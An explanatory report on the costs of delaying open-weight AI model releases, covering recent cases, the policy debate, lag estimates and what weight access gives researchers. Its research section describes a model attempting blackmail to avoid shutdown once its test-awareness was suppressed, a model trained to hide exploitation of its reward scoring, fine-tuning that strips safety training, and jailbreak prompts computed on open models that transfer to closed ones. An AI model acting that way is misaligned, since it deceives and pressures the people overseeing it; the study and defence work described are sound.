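# The costs of delaying open-weight releases for research, competition and adopters

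## What a delayed release withholds, and who objects

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, examine its inner workings and alter it. Some developers sell the model as an online service first and publish the weights days or weeks later, while others hold back the whole model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took most of 2019 to publish the largest version of its language model GPT-2. In 2026, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China and Mistral AI in France made users wait between eleven days and a little over three weeks for the weights.

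The usual argument for waiting is that nobody can recall weights once they are public, so the developer should look for dangers beforehand. Many software companies, chip makers and open-source advocates answer that restrictions on open weights slow safety research and protect companies that sell closed models from competition.

### What the weights give a user

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the fixed numbers used in those calculations. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, with or without the training data and code.

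Most people use models only through hosted access, in which the model runs on the servers of its developer or another company and users exchange text with it through an app or a programming interface (API). The host can read the traffic, block requests, close accounts and retire the model. Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that Mistral launched a document-reading model, OCR 4, on 23 June 2026 and set its retirement for 30 September. Customers of OCR 4 had to move to its successor. Mistral also set 31 October as the last day on which it would host GLM-5.2, a model made by Z.ai. But Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, as the research firm SemiAnalysis noted, so anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely.

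Having the weights also allows unrestricted fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a task or changes how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service (Mistral has done so since June 2024), but the host then decides which models and methods to offer. Having the weights also gives white-box access, the ability to read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Over an ordinary API, a researcher sees only the question and the answer. With white-box access, a researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested can search the activations for a pattern associated with that recognition, suppress the pattern, and see whether the answers change.

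Few individuals can run the largest models even after a release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October 2026 model, take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Most users of such a model therefore benefit from its release indirectly, through rival hosts and people who make adapted or compressed copies. Hugging Face's download page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 listed 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

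### Closed windows and postponements

People use "delay" for two situations that affect users very differently. In a closed window, the public can use the model as a hosted service, but the developer has not yet released its weights. In a postponement, the public has access to neither the hosted service nor the weights.

| What a user wants to do | Closed window | Postponement | After release of the weights |
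|---|---|---|---|
| Put the model to work | Yes, on the developer's terms and within its capacity | No | Yes, on their own hardware or through any host the licence allows |
| Keep prompts and documents in-house | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune | Only if the developer sells it as a service | No | Yes, by any method |
| Read or change activations | No | No | Yes |
| Keep one version for good | No | No | Yes |
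| Remove the safeguards | Only by tricking the service | No | Yes, by retraining |

If a developer lets people use a model but withholds its weights for a time, someone who wants a chatbot loses almost nothing. A researcher who studies activations needs the weights, and so loses nearly as much as if the developer had postponed the whole release.

Hosted access is also limited by the provider's computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Would-be subscribers had to wait, and other companies that might have hosted the model didn't have the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of release policies, adds that hosted control can expose prompts to the provider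 and exclude users through price or eligibility rules.

Some developers add a defender-first window, a period in which selected security teams have a model before the public does, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in software. This window can run during a postponement. In a looser form, it can run alongside a closed window, so that the public can use the hosted model while selected partners examine it more closely.

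### The delays so far

Six cases cover most of the range.

| Model and developer | Public hosted access | Release of weights | Wait | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI | None | Smallest version 14 February 2019, largest 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Concern about malicious use |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI | None before the weights | 5 August 2025, after postponements in June and July | About three weeks past the July date | More safety tests (July postponement) |
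| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | None on its release page |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | Promised for two weeks later, since carried out | About two weeks | To test and strengthen safety controls |
| Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days | None in its changelog |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days | None reported |

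OpenAI delayed the largest version of GPT-2 but released smaller ones in the meantime. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Until November, researchers could study the smaller models but not the one that had prompted the worry.

OpenAI gave the public no access to gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, until the final release. In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the team needed time to review "high-risk areas" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said the reason was that it "can't be deprecated".

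Z.ai gave a more specific reason, warning that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it had to delay releasing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the technical summary that accompanies the download, describes a cyber capability that "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that vetted security partners took part in the two weeks of evaluation. It contrasted this temporary restraint with the standing registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their models most capable of hacking.

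For the other three models, the developers announced a release date and kept to it, but did not explain the delay. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) was a countdown page with a sign-up for email alerts. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirmed the release on 27 July. Scientific American dates the unveiling to 17 July, which would make the wait ten days rather than eleven. Mistral's changelog dates the preview of Large 4 to 6 October, with open weights "coming soon", and the Austrian site news.at dates the download to 29 October. Sources also differ by a day on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives 23 October for the announcement and 4 November for the weights, while IT之家, on Chinese time, gives 24 October and 5 November, so the wait is twelve days either way.

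Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse Spark without open weights in April 2026 and offered Muse Spark Open for download in October. TechCentral.ie described the October model as a new one, built for programming and for agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Without evidence that the two models share weights, the six months between them don't count as a seventh closed window, which would be far longer than the other six. Meta's policy is closer to permanently withholding its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said that it generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, and Meta has kept the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary.

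Only three of the six delays came with a safety reason. Users who want the weights lose the same eleven or twelve days whatever the developer's motive, but if nobody spends that time on testing, no safety benefit offsets the loss. Such delays may have ordinary causes, such as unfinished documentation. They may also benefit the developer commercially, since it is the model's only seller until the weights are released.

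### Why developers wait

A developer who finds a flaw in a hosted model can add a filter, swap in a corrected version or shut the service down. None of these steps affects copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. The developer therefore cannot undo a release, but one who waits can still publish later. This difference matters more the less people know about the model's dangers.

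In a statement on 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests before the release of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic makes the Claude models and does not publish their weights. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever having sought a ban. He worries that people could use capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. With open weights, he wrote, it is very hard to apply guardrails or monitor use, and a developer cannot withdraw what it has released. He names no waiting period, but mandatory tests would in practice delay release until they were finished.

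Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) starts from the same point but is more favourable to openness. The company had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It had first tested them internally, had four outside organisations examine them, and fine-tuned them to bring out the worst they could do. It judged that they added little to the risk from open models already available. For more dangerous models, the paper proposes widening access in stages.

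That fine-tuning study points to a second difficulty besides recall. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives the example of a model trained not to hack, which anyone can then retrain to hack. This limits what a developer can achieve by delaying release to improve refusals. Commey grants that removable safeguards still deter casual misuse, but he assumes in his model that sophisticated attackers will remove them.

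Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports company figures showing that the published model solves 81 per cent of the problems on a hard hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. Restoring a missing skill is probably harder than removing a refusal, but a drop of that size leaves most of the skill in place.

### The case against restriction

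The objectors' main document is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The debut of Kimi K3 set off the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Published counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counted 35 companies at the launch. PPC Land reported 77 signatories three days later, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, listed 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft listed more than 270 as of 3 August.

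The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they deny that control by a few companies is safer. They argue that closed models can suffer break-ins or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if much of the economy depends on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Open weights let a broad community look for vulnerabilities and build protections, as happened with open-source software. They also argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies work from an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices, that the resulting competition extends to chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers avoid depending on one supplier.

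Amodei accepts most of the economic argument. He disputes two claims about safety, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects attackers to benefit more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise. He wants tests to decide the matter, which is reasonable, but the signatories could reply that outside researchers with access to the weights are among those best placed to run them.

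The letter argues against prohibition and "premature restrictions", and a two-week wait is not obviously either. Several signatories have delayed releases themselves. OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss a year earlier, and Mistral signed in the summer and ran a 23-day closed window in October. The letter supports a case against delay only if one assumes that a model's useful life is short enough for weeks to matter. That assumption has some support. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after Kimi K3, so K3's closed window took up a ninth of its time as the company's best model.

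Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and signed the letter, makes an argument that bears more directly on delay. He writes that a company can cut off harmful users only if they are its customers, because that power comes from the contract for a hosted service. Defenders of closed models value this power, but he says the people Amodei fears were never customers. They can download any of some two million open models from Hugging Face, and several of the strongest come from developers outside US jurisdiction.

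Krikorian is right wherever an equally dangerous model is already available for download. The argument weakens when the withheld model is better at the dangerous task than any open model, as Z.ai claimed GLM-5.3 was at finding software vulnerabilities. Until the weights are released, anyone who wants that model must steal it or use a hosted service, and the host can refuse them. Commey makes the more general point that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. If well-funded attackers have other ways and ordinary defenders do not, the delay hinders the defenders but not those attackers.

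### What each party stands to gain

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so downloadable models bring it more buyers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, while Together AI and Fireworks AI host models that other companies have trained. Replit and other application makers pay for AI by use, so cheaper models lower their costs. OpenAI stands out on the list because its leading models are closed, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the big AI companies' support was genuine.

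Mozilla has an interest in open software generally. Krikorian cites Mozilla's own report that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about four per cent of the money, and he advises developers to build on open tools, the kind of product Mozilla supports. He also says the loudest safety arguments arrived when models became cheap, though he does not allege a conspiracy.

Anthropic has the most obvious stake on the other side, because good open models compete with the closed models it sells. Amodei replies that he does not want a ban, which he says would protect American AI companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic also sells to the US government and defence customers, and doubts that the company's arguments about China are safety arguments at all. Thinking Machines Lab recommends hosted fine-tuning as one of the intermediate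 stages, and it earns money from Tinker, a service for customising models.

The companies that run closed windows also have an interest in them, because they keep all of the hosting business until release. Their licences show that they want a share of it afterwards too. Anyone offering Mistral Large 4 as a service to others needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro for others and take in more than 20 million dollars a year.

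Most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author counts himself part of the AI safety movement.

General positions for and against openness are of limited help to someone who must decide on a delay or judge one. That person needs to know how much a given delay takes away, allowing for substitutes (other available models that would do the same job) and the open-closed lag (the time an open-weight model needs to match a closed one). They also need to know what safety and interpretability researchers lose while they wait for white-box access, whether the wait protects established AI companies from competitors, and whether it does more harm to smaller firms and poorer countries that had planned to build on the weights. They then need to ask what a developer can learn in a few weeks that would change the decision to release,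 or the model. The value of that information is how much better the decision is likely to turn out because someone learned it in time. The remaining questions are how to compare that value with losses that fall on other people and, if some delay is justified, what terms would reduce those losses.

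## How to measure what a delay takes away

When a release is delayed, a user loses only what the withheld model would have added over the best substitute they can get, and only until the model is released or a substitute matches it. A user who already has an equally good model loses nothing, however long the delay.

### The substitute test

For a single user, $i$, the cost of a delay is a sum over its days:

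$$C_i = \sum_{t=1}^{D} \max\bigl(0,\; V_i(t) - S_i(t)\bigr)$$

$D$ is the number of days between when the developer could have published the weights and when it did. $V_i(t)$ is what the weights would be worth to user $i$ on day $t$, after the cost of running them. $S_i(t)$ is the value of the best substitute the user can get that day, which may be another downloadable model, a hosted service or whatever the user relied on before. The maximum prevents any day from counting as a gain, because a user whose substitute is better keeps using it. The total cost is the sum of $C_i$ over all users.

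Suppose a hospital would gain 1,000 euros a day from a withheld model and gains 700 from the one it already runs. A 12-day delay costs it 12 × 300, or 3,600 euros. If, at the end of the eighth day, a rival publishes a model worth 900 euros a day to the hospital, the last four days cost only 100 euros each, and the total falls to 2,800 euros.

While a model's weights are withheld, its hosted service counts as a substitute, so the measured loss from the delay is close to zero for anyone who can use that service. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server must instead measure its loss by comparing the withheld model with the best one it can download.

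The sum counts the days of delay as permanently lost. This is correct if a better model will arrive on the same date regardless of the delay, because a later release then leaves fewer days of use. If the delay also pushes back the better model, the sum overstates the loss.

Commey uses a simpler version in which a user either has an adequate substitute or has none. He defines adequacy for one named capability, so a model may be a substitute for finding software flaws without being one for deploying the repairs. By time $t$, a release adds

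$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the user can be expected to have, where $q$ is the usefulness of the capability and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the probability that the user still has no substitute. The rate $\lambda$ combines all the ways of getting one, such as a rival's release or the user's own development work, and the average wait is $1/\lambda$. Commey sets separate rates for attackers and defenders, who may find substitutes at different speeds, and his values are illustrative assumptions.

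If a substitute takes four months to appear on average, the chance that none has appeared is 91 per cent after 11 days and 22 per cent after six months. The days of a short delay therefore count almost in full, while the later days of a long one count for less. A 180-day delay is about 16 times as long as an 11-day one, but on these assumptions it takes away only about nine times as much.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

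Four months is also a common estimate of the open-closed lag, which is how long people who need weights wait for capabilities that users of closed models already have. The lag is a reasonable guess at the wait for a substitute only if the withheld model is as capable as the best closed models. If it is weaker, a comparable downloadable model will usually appear sooner.

The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model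 scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of the resamplings.

Epoch's rule for a match is lenient. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The longer figure is more suitable if "matching" means "at least as good". Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

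Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Closed developers sometimes don't release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models* measured the second effect with data from 17 benchmarks. For each score threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. Based on roughly 110 of these measurements, open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

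The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on public test questions, or on questions like them. But part of the difference may come from the testing. Some evaluators run Chinese open models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there could lower the scores. OpenAI's access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, may also have raised its results.

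The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months for hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

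AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises and its simulated networks lack active defenders. It may also have slightly underrated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It warns against applying the figures to other capabilities. The cyber lag has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI found in its internal tests of models from 2025, while Epoch's general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

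A decision about one model requires dates for that model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high as each open-weight model to when that model's weights became public. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, its Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

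Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. For the last 11 of those days, or about 12 per cent of the lag, Moonshot offered K3 to the public without releasing its weights. Publishing them at launch would have cut the lag only to 84 days, because most of the wait came from the time it took to produce a model that good.

K3.1 Pro's closed window lasted 12 days, which is 19 per cent of its 64-day lag. K3's window was almost as long, at 11 days, but made up a smaller share of its lag because Moonshot was then further behind the closed leaders. The share also rises quickly with the length of the window. If Moonshot had held K3's weights for 90 days, the lag would have been 174 days, almost the same as Ergo's.

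### Two closed windows compared

A lag in days doesn't measure how much better the leading models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. Estimating what a delay takes away requires comparing the withheld model with the best downloadable one at the same time and on the same scale.

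Artificial Analysis tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced version 5 on 27 October 2026, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 were still unavailable. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists K3.1 Pro at 46. Reportedly, the best downloadable model scored 32 on the same version and the preview of Large 4 scored 25.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 |
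|---|---|---|
| Score during the closed window | 46 | 25 |
| Best score among downloadable models | 32 | 32 |
| Advantage over that model | 14 points | None |
| Length of the closed window | 12 days | 23 days |
| Advantage multiplied by days | 168 | 0 |

Moonshot's window withheld a good deal of general capability that people could not already download, while Mistral's withheld none, though it was almost twice as long. The last row is only a rough proxy for the loss, since it assumes each extra point is worth the same to every user on every day.

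The 32 may be too low, because Moonshot AI's own Kimi K3 had been downloadable since July but has no score on the current index at its strongest setting. At its low setting it scores 17. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives the strongest setting 44, but apparently on an earlier version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the older Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April, eight points more than K3.1 Pro has now.

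Raschka's dates can be used in place of K3's missing score, because they come from a separate index designed for comparisons over time. Closed models had reached K3's level by 23 April and K3.1 Pro's by 1 September, so even compared with K3, the withheld weights represented about 131 days of progress among closed models. A user already running K3 probably lost less than 14 points' worth of capability, but the loss was still substantial. The result for Mistral holds regardless, because a score for K3 could only raise the best downloadable score.

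### When the average score misleads

A model with a high average may still not be a substitute for a particular user, because its licence may rule it out. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) sorted the main open-weight models by their licence terms. The licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open set the same kind of revenue limit for hosting companies as the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss have permissive licences without that limit. A large hosting company that cannot reach an agreement with Moonshot must therefore look for a substitute among the permissively licensed models. But it also loses little from a delay to the next Kimi model, since it could not have sold access to that model either.

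Country of origin can matter as much. Some organisations do not allow Chinese models. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model overall, K3.1 Pro, was at a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. An organisation that excludes Chinese models loses nothing when Moonshot, a Chinese developer, delays one, but it may lose more from a Mistral delay than the index comparison suggests, because it cannot use any Chinese models that rank above Large 4 as substitutes.

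Language ability is harder to judge from the index. Artificial Analysis reports multilingual ability separately and leaves it out of the main score, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A firm choosing between models that score 32 and 25 would have to test both in Czech to learn which one handles Czech customer letters better.

The effect of a delay also depends on the model's size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses less than 4 per cent of its weights for each word fragment it processes, but the computer must still store all of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best index scores available on different hardware. The best score was ten points below the top for a user with one server and 23 points below for a user with a single graphics processor. Someone with one processor would lose nothing directly if Moonshot delayed a giant model for a year,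 but a short delay to a small model with a modest score could matter much more to them.

An average lag can also hide differences between skills. Epoch AI's general estimate is four months, but its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes joint British and American government tests in which K3 was far worse at hacking than the leading American models but better than any earlier open-weight model. Before K3's weights were released, a security team that needed a downloadable model for this work therefore had no equal substitute. Mozilla reports that K3 debuted ahead of the closed models at the top of a public ranking for building websites, which is based on developers' blind votes.

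Some users gain little from ability beyond a certain level. Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. It found that both could handle tasks of under eight hours and neither could handle tasks of more than twelve, so the closed models' lead of about four months mattered only for tasks between those lengths. One programmer, commenting on *How far behind are open models*, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose a much smaller open model because it forced him to supervise the work and so keep understanding the code.

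Someone judging a delay should divide the users into groups and, for each group, rule out the models it can't use because of its licensing needs, purchasing rules or hardware. They should then compare the withheld model with the best remaining one on tests that resemble the group's work.

### How quickly newer models take over

The median time a model spends at the top is about seven weeks, according to a figure credited to Epoch. This is the lead among all models, which closed models have held, not the lead among open-weight models. A 12-day delay takes up about a quarter of a seven-week lead, but only 3 per cent of a year-long lead.

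The scores that Epoch AI published with its lag estimate show similarly quick changes in the lead. In early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest score for 14 days before Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it. GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead after another 14 days, and GPT-5.5 Pro 49 days after that. These models were only one or two points apart, well within the margin of error, so some of the changes may not reflect real differences.

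The cycle is somewhat longer for a single developer of open-weight models. Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 after 83 days, K3 after another 87 and K3.1 Pro after another 99. But rivals can end a model's lead sooner. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took the open-weight lead in June, and Alibaba previewed a very large model three days after K3's launch and promised to publish the weights. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that eight days of launches had changed which models offered the most capability for the money.

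When new models come out faster, a delay of the same length takes up a larger share of the time in which a model is worth choosing, though each lost day does no more harm in itself. This matters most to users who must invest in a model before they benefit from it, and less to users with modest needs, who can keep running an older model for years.

Suppose a firm needs 20 days to adapt a model and 25 days of use to recover the expense, and it will switch as soon as something better appears. If the model stays ahead for 49 days, the firm gets 29 days of use and the project pays off. After a 12-day delay, it would get only 17, so it does not start the project. The delay removes about a quarter of the model's time ahead but all of its benefit to the firm. If the model stayed ahead for a year, the same delay would leave 333 days of use, and the firm would still start the project.

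## The cost to safety and interpretability research

A researcher waiting for one model's weights can often study another model in the meantime, if the question is about language models in general. Studying another model, however well it scores, can't answer questions about the withheld model itself, such as whether someone could train away its safeguards. How much a delay harms research therefore depends on which studies need weights, and which of those need the newest ones.

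### Studies that an API cannot support

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the activations inside its Claude models. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. Emails in its inbox showed that the executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed from its activations the directions associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of these runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. With only API access, the researchers would have seen 180 harmless answers and many remarks about a test, but they would have had no direct way to find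 out whether the two were connected.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside interpretability researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, offers a less interesting possible explanation for the result. The edit may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and what a model has already written affects what it does next. The reviewer still expects some real effect. Settling the question would take more experiments on the same activations.

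The method behind the experiment shows why the weights are necessary. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ of the model and position $t$ in the text. Anthropic's researchers calculated how a small change in them would alter the activations at the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the answer over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

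They call this the Jacobian lens. It multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, rescales the result and applies the model's output matrix to get a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Researchers can't do this through an ordinary API, because it doesn't let them trace the calculation back through the layers to compute the derivative, or give them the output matrix, which is part of the weights.

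Probes are a simpler way to read activations. To build one, researchers run two known kinds of text through a model and train a small classifier to distinguish them using only the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Prompting can reveal pandering but can never rule it out, because there are too many possible prompts to try. If no probe could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much better evidence that the model does not treat the two groups differently.

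A probe detects only what the researcher chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to recognisable concepts, including some that nobody had thought to test for.

Researchers also train faults into models to check whether their methods can find them. Anthropic's team applied the Jacobian lens to a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit biases in the scoring system used in its training, and to hide this. Even on unrelated prompts, such as simple multiplication, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, which never happened in a comparison model without the planted fault. Such experiments require control over the model's training and access to its activations afterwards.

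Researchers can test whether a model's safeguards survive modification only by modifying that model's own weights. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. While the weights are withheld, outsiders cannot run that test on the model that will be released. They can prompt the hosted version, but the host may also filter requests and answers, using filters that people who later download the weights will not get. Outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal comes from such a filter or from the model itself.

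Researchers need the same weights to replicate a study exactly. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, point out that nobody can repeat a study of a closed model once its developer has retired the version studied. They describe a team that tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability through the public website without official information about which version it was using.

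### What researchers have done with weights

Miller and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. Some of these 242 papers appear under more than one family, so the percentages below are shares of 258 entries. One entry can fall under several uses.

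| Use | What the researchers did | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapted a model to a task, or tried out a training method | 67% |
| Examination | Studied weights, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Made a model smaller so that it needs less hardware | 27% |
| Other modification | Changed a model's speed, behaviour or capacity for long texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Added general knowledge, such as Spanish or medicine, from large bodies of text | 8% |
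| Combination | Merged models, or joined a language model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how a model runs on particular devices | 1% |

The CSET team reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models. In 129 of them, researchers used GPT-4 or Claude 3, always by prompting. Only a separate search found papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model. There were eight, and all used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

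The study shows that researchers use model weights for kinds of work that they mostly don't do through an API. It cannot show how much research a delay would hold up, because the team deliberately left out papers that only involved prompting open models. Most of the papers are about computer science in general, and the categories describe what researchers did to a model rather than why, so some safety work is classed as modification. For example, a team in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for refusing harmful requests, then edited them so that the models better resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards.

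The sample also partly supports the view that research can wait. GPT-2 accounts for 49 of the 258 entries, even though OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, in a paper since cited more than 4,000 times. A year later, a university team used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and the field adopted it widely. By then GPT-2 was far behind the best closed models. Waiting a few weeks for the newest weights would have made no difference to work of this kind.

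### Whether findings from small models carry over

Most of the open models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If everything researchers learned from the smaller models also held for the largest, delaying the largest would set research back very little.

Some findings do carry over between models of different sizes. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They paired features from each model's sparse autoencoder that tended to be active on the same text, then measured how similarly the two models arranged them. The middle layers matched best, and the early and late layers much less well. But Kimi K3 is about 300 times the size of the larger Gemma model, so the comparison covers only a small part of the size range up to the models whose release developers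 now delay.

Attacks can also carry over from one developer's models to another's. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from calculations on open models. With the weights, an attacker or auditor can work out which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, but they sometimes work on other models. A researcher may not need the newest weights to warn about this sort of weakness.

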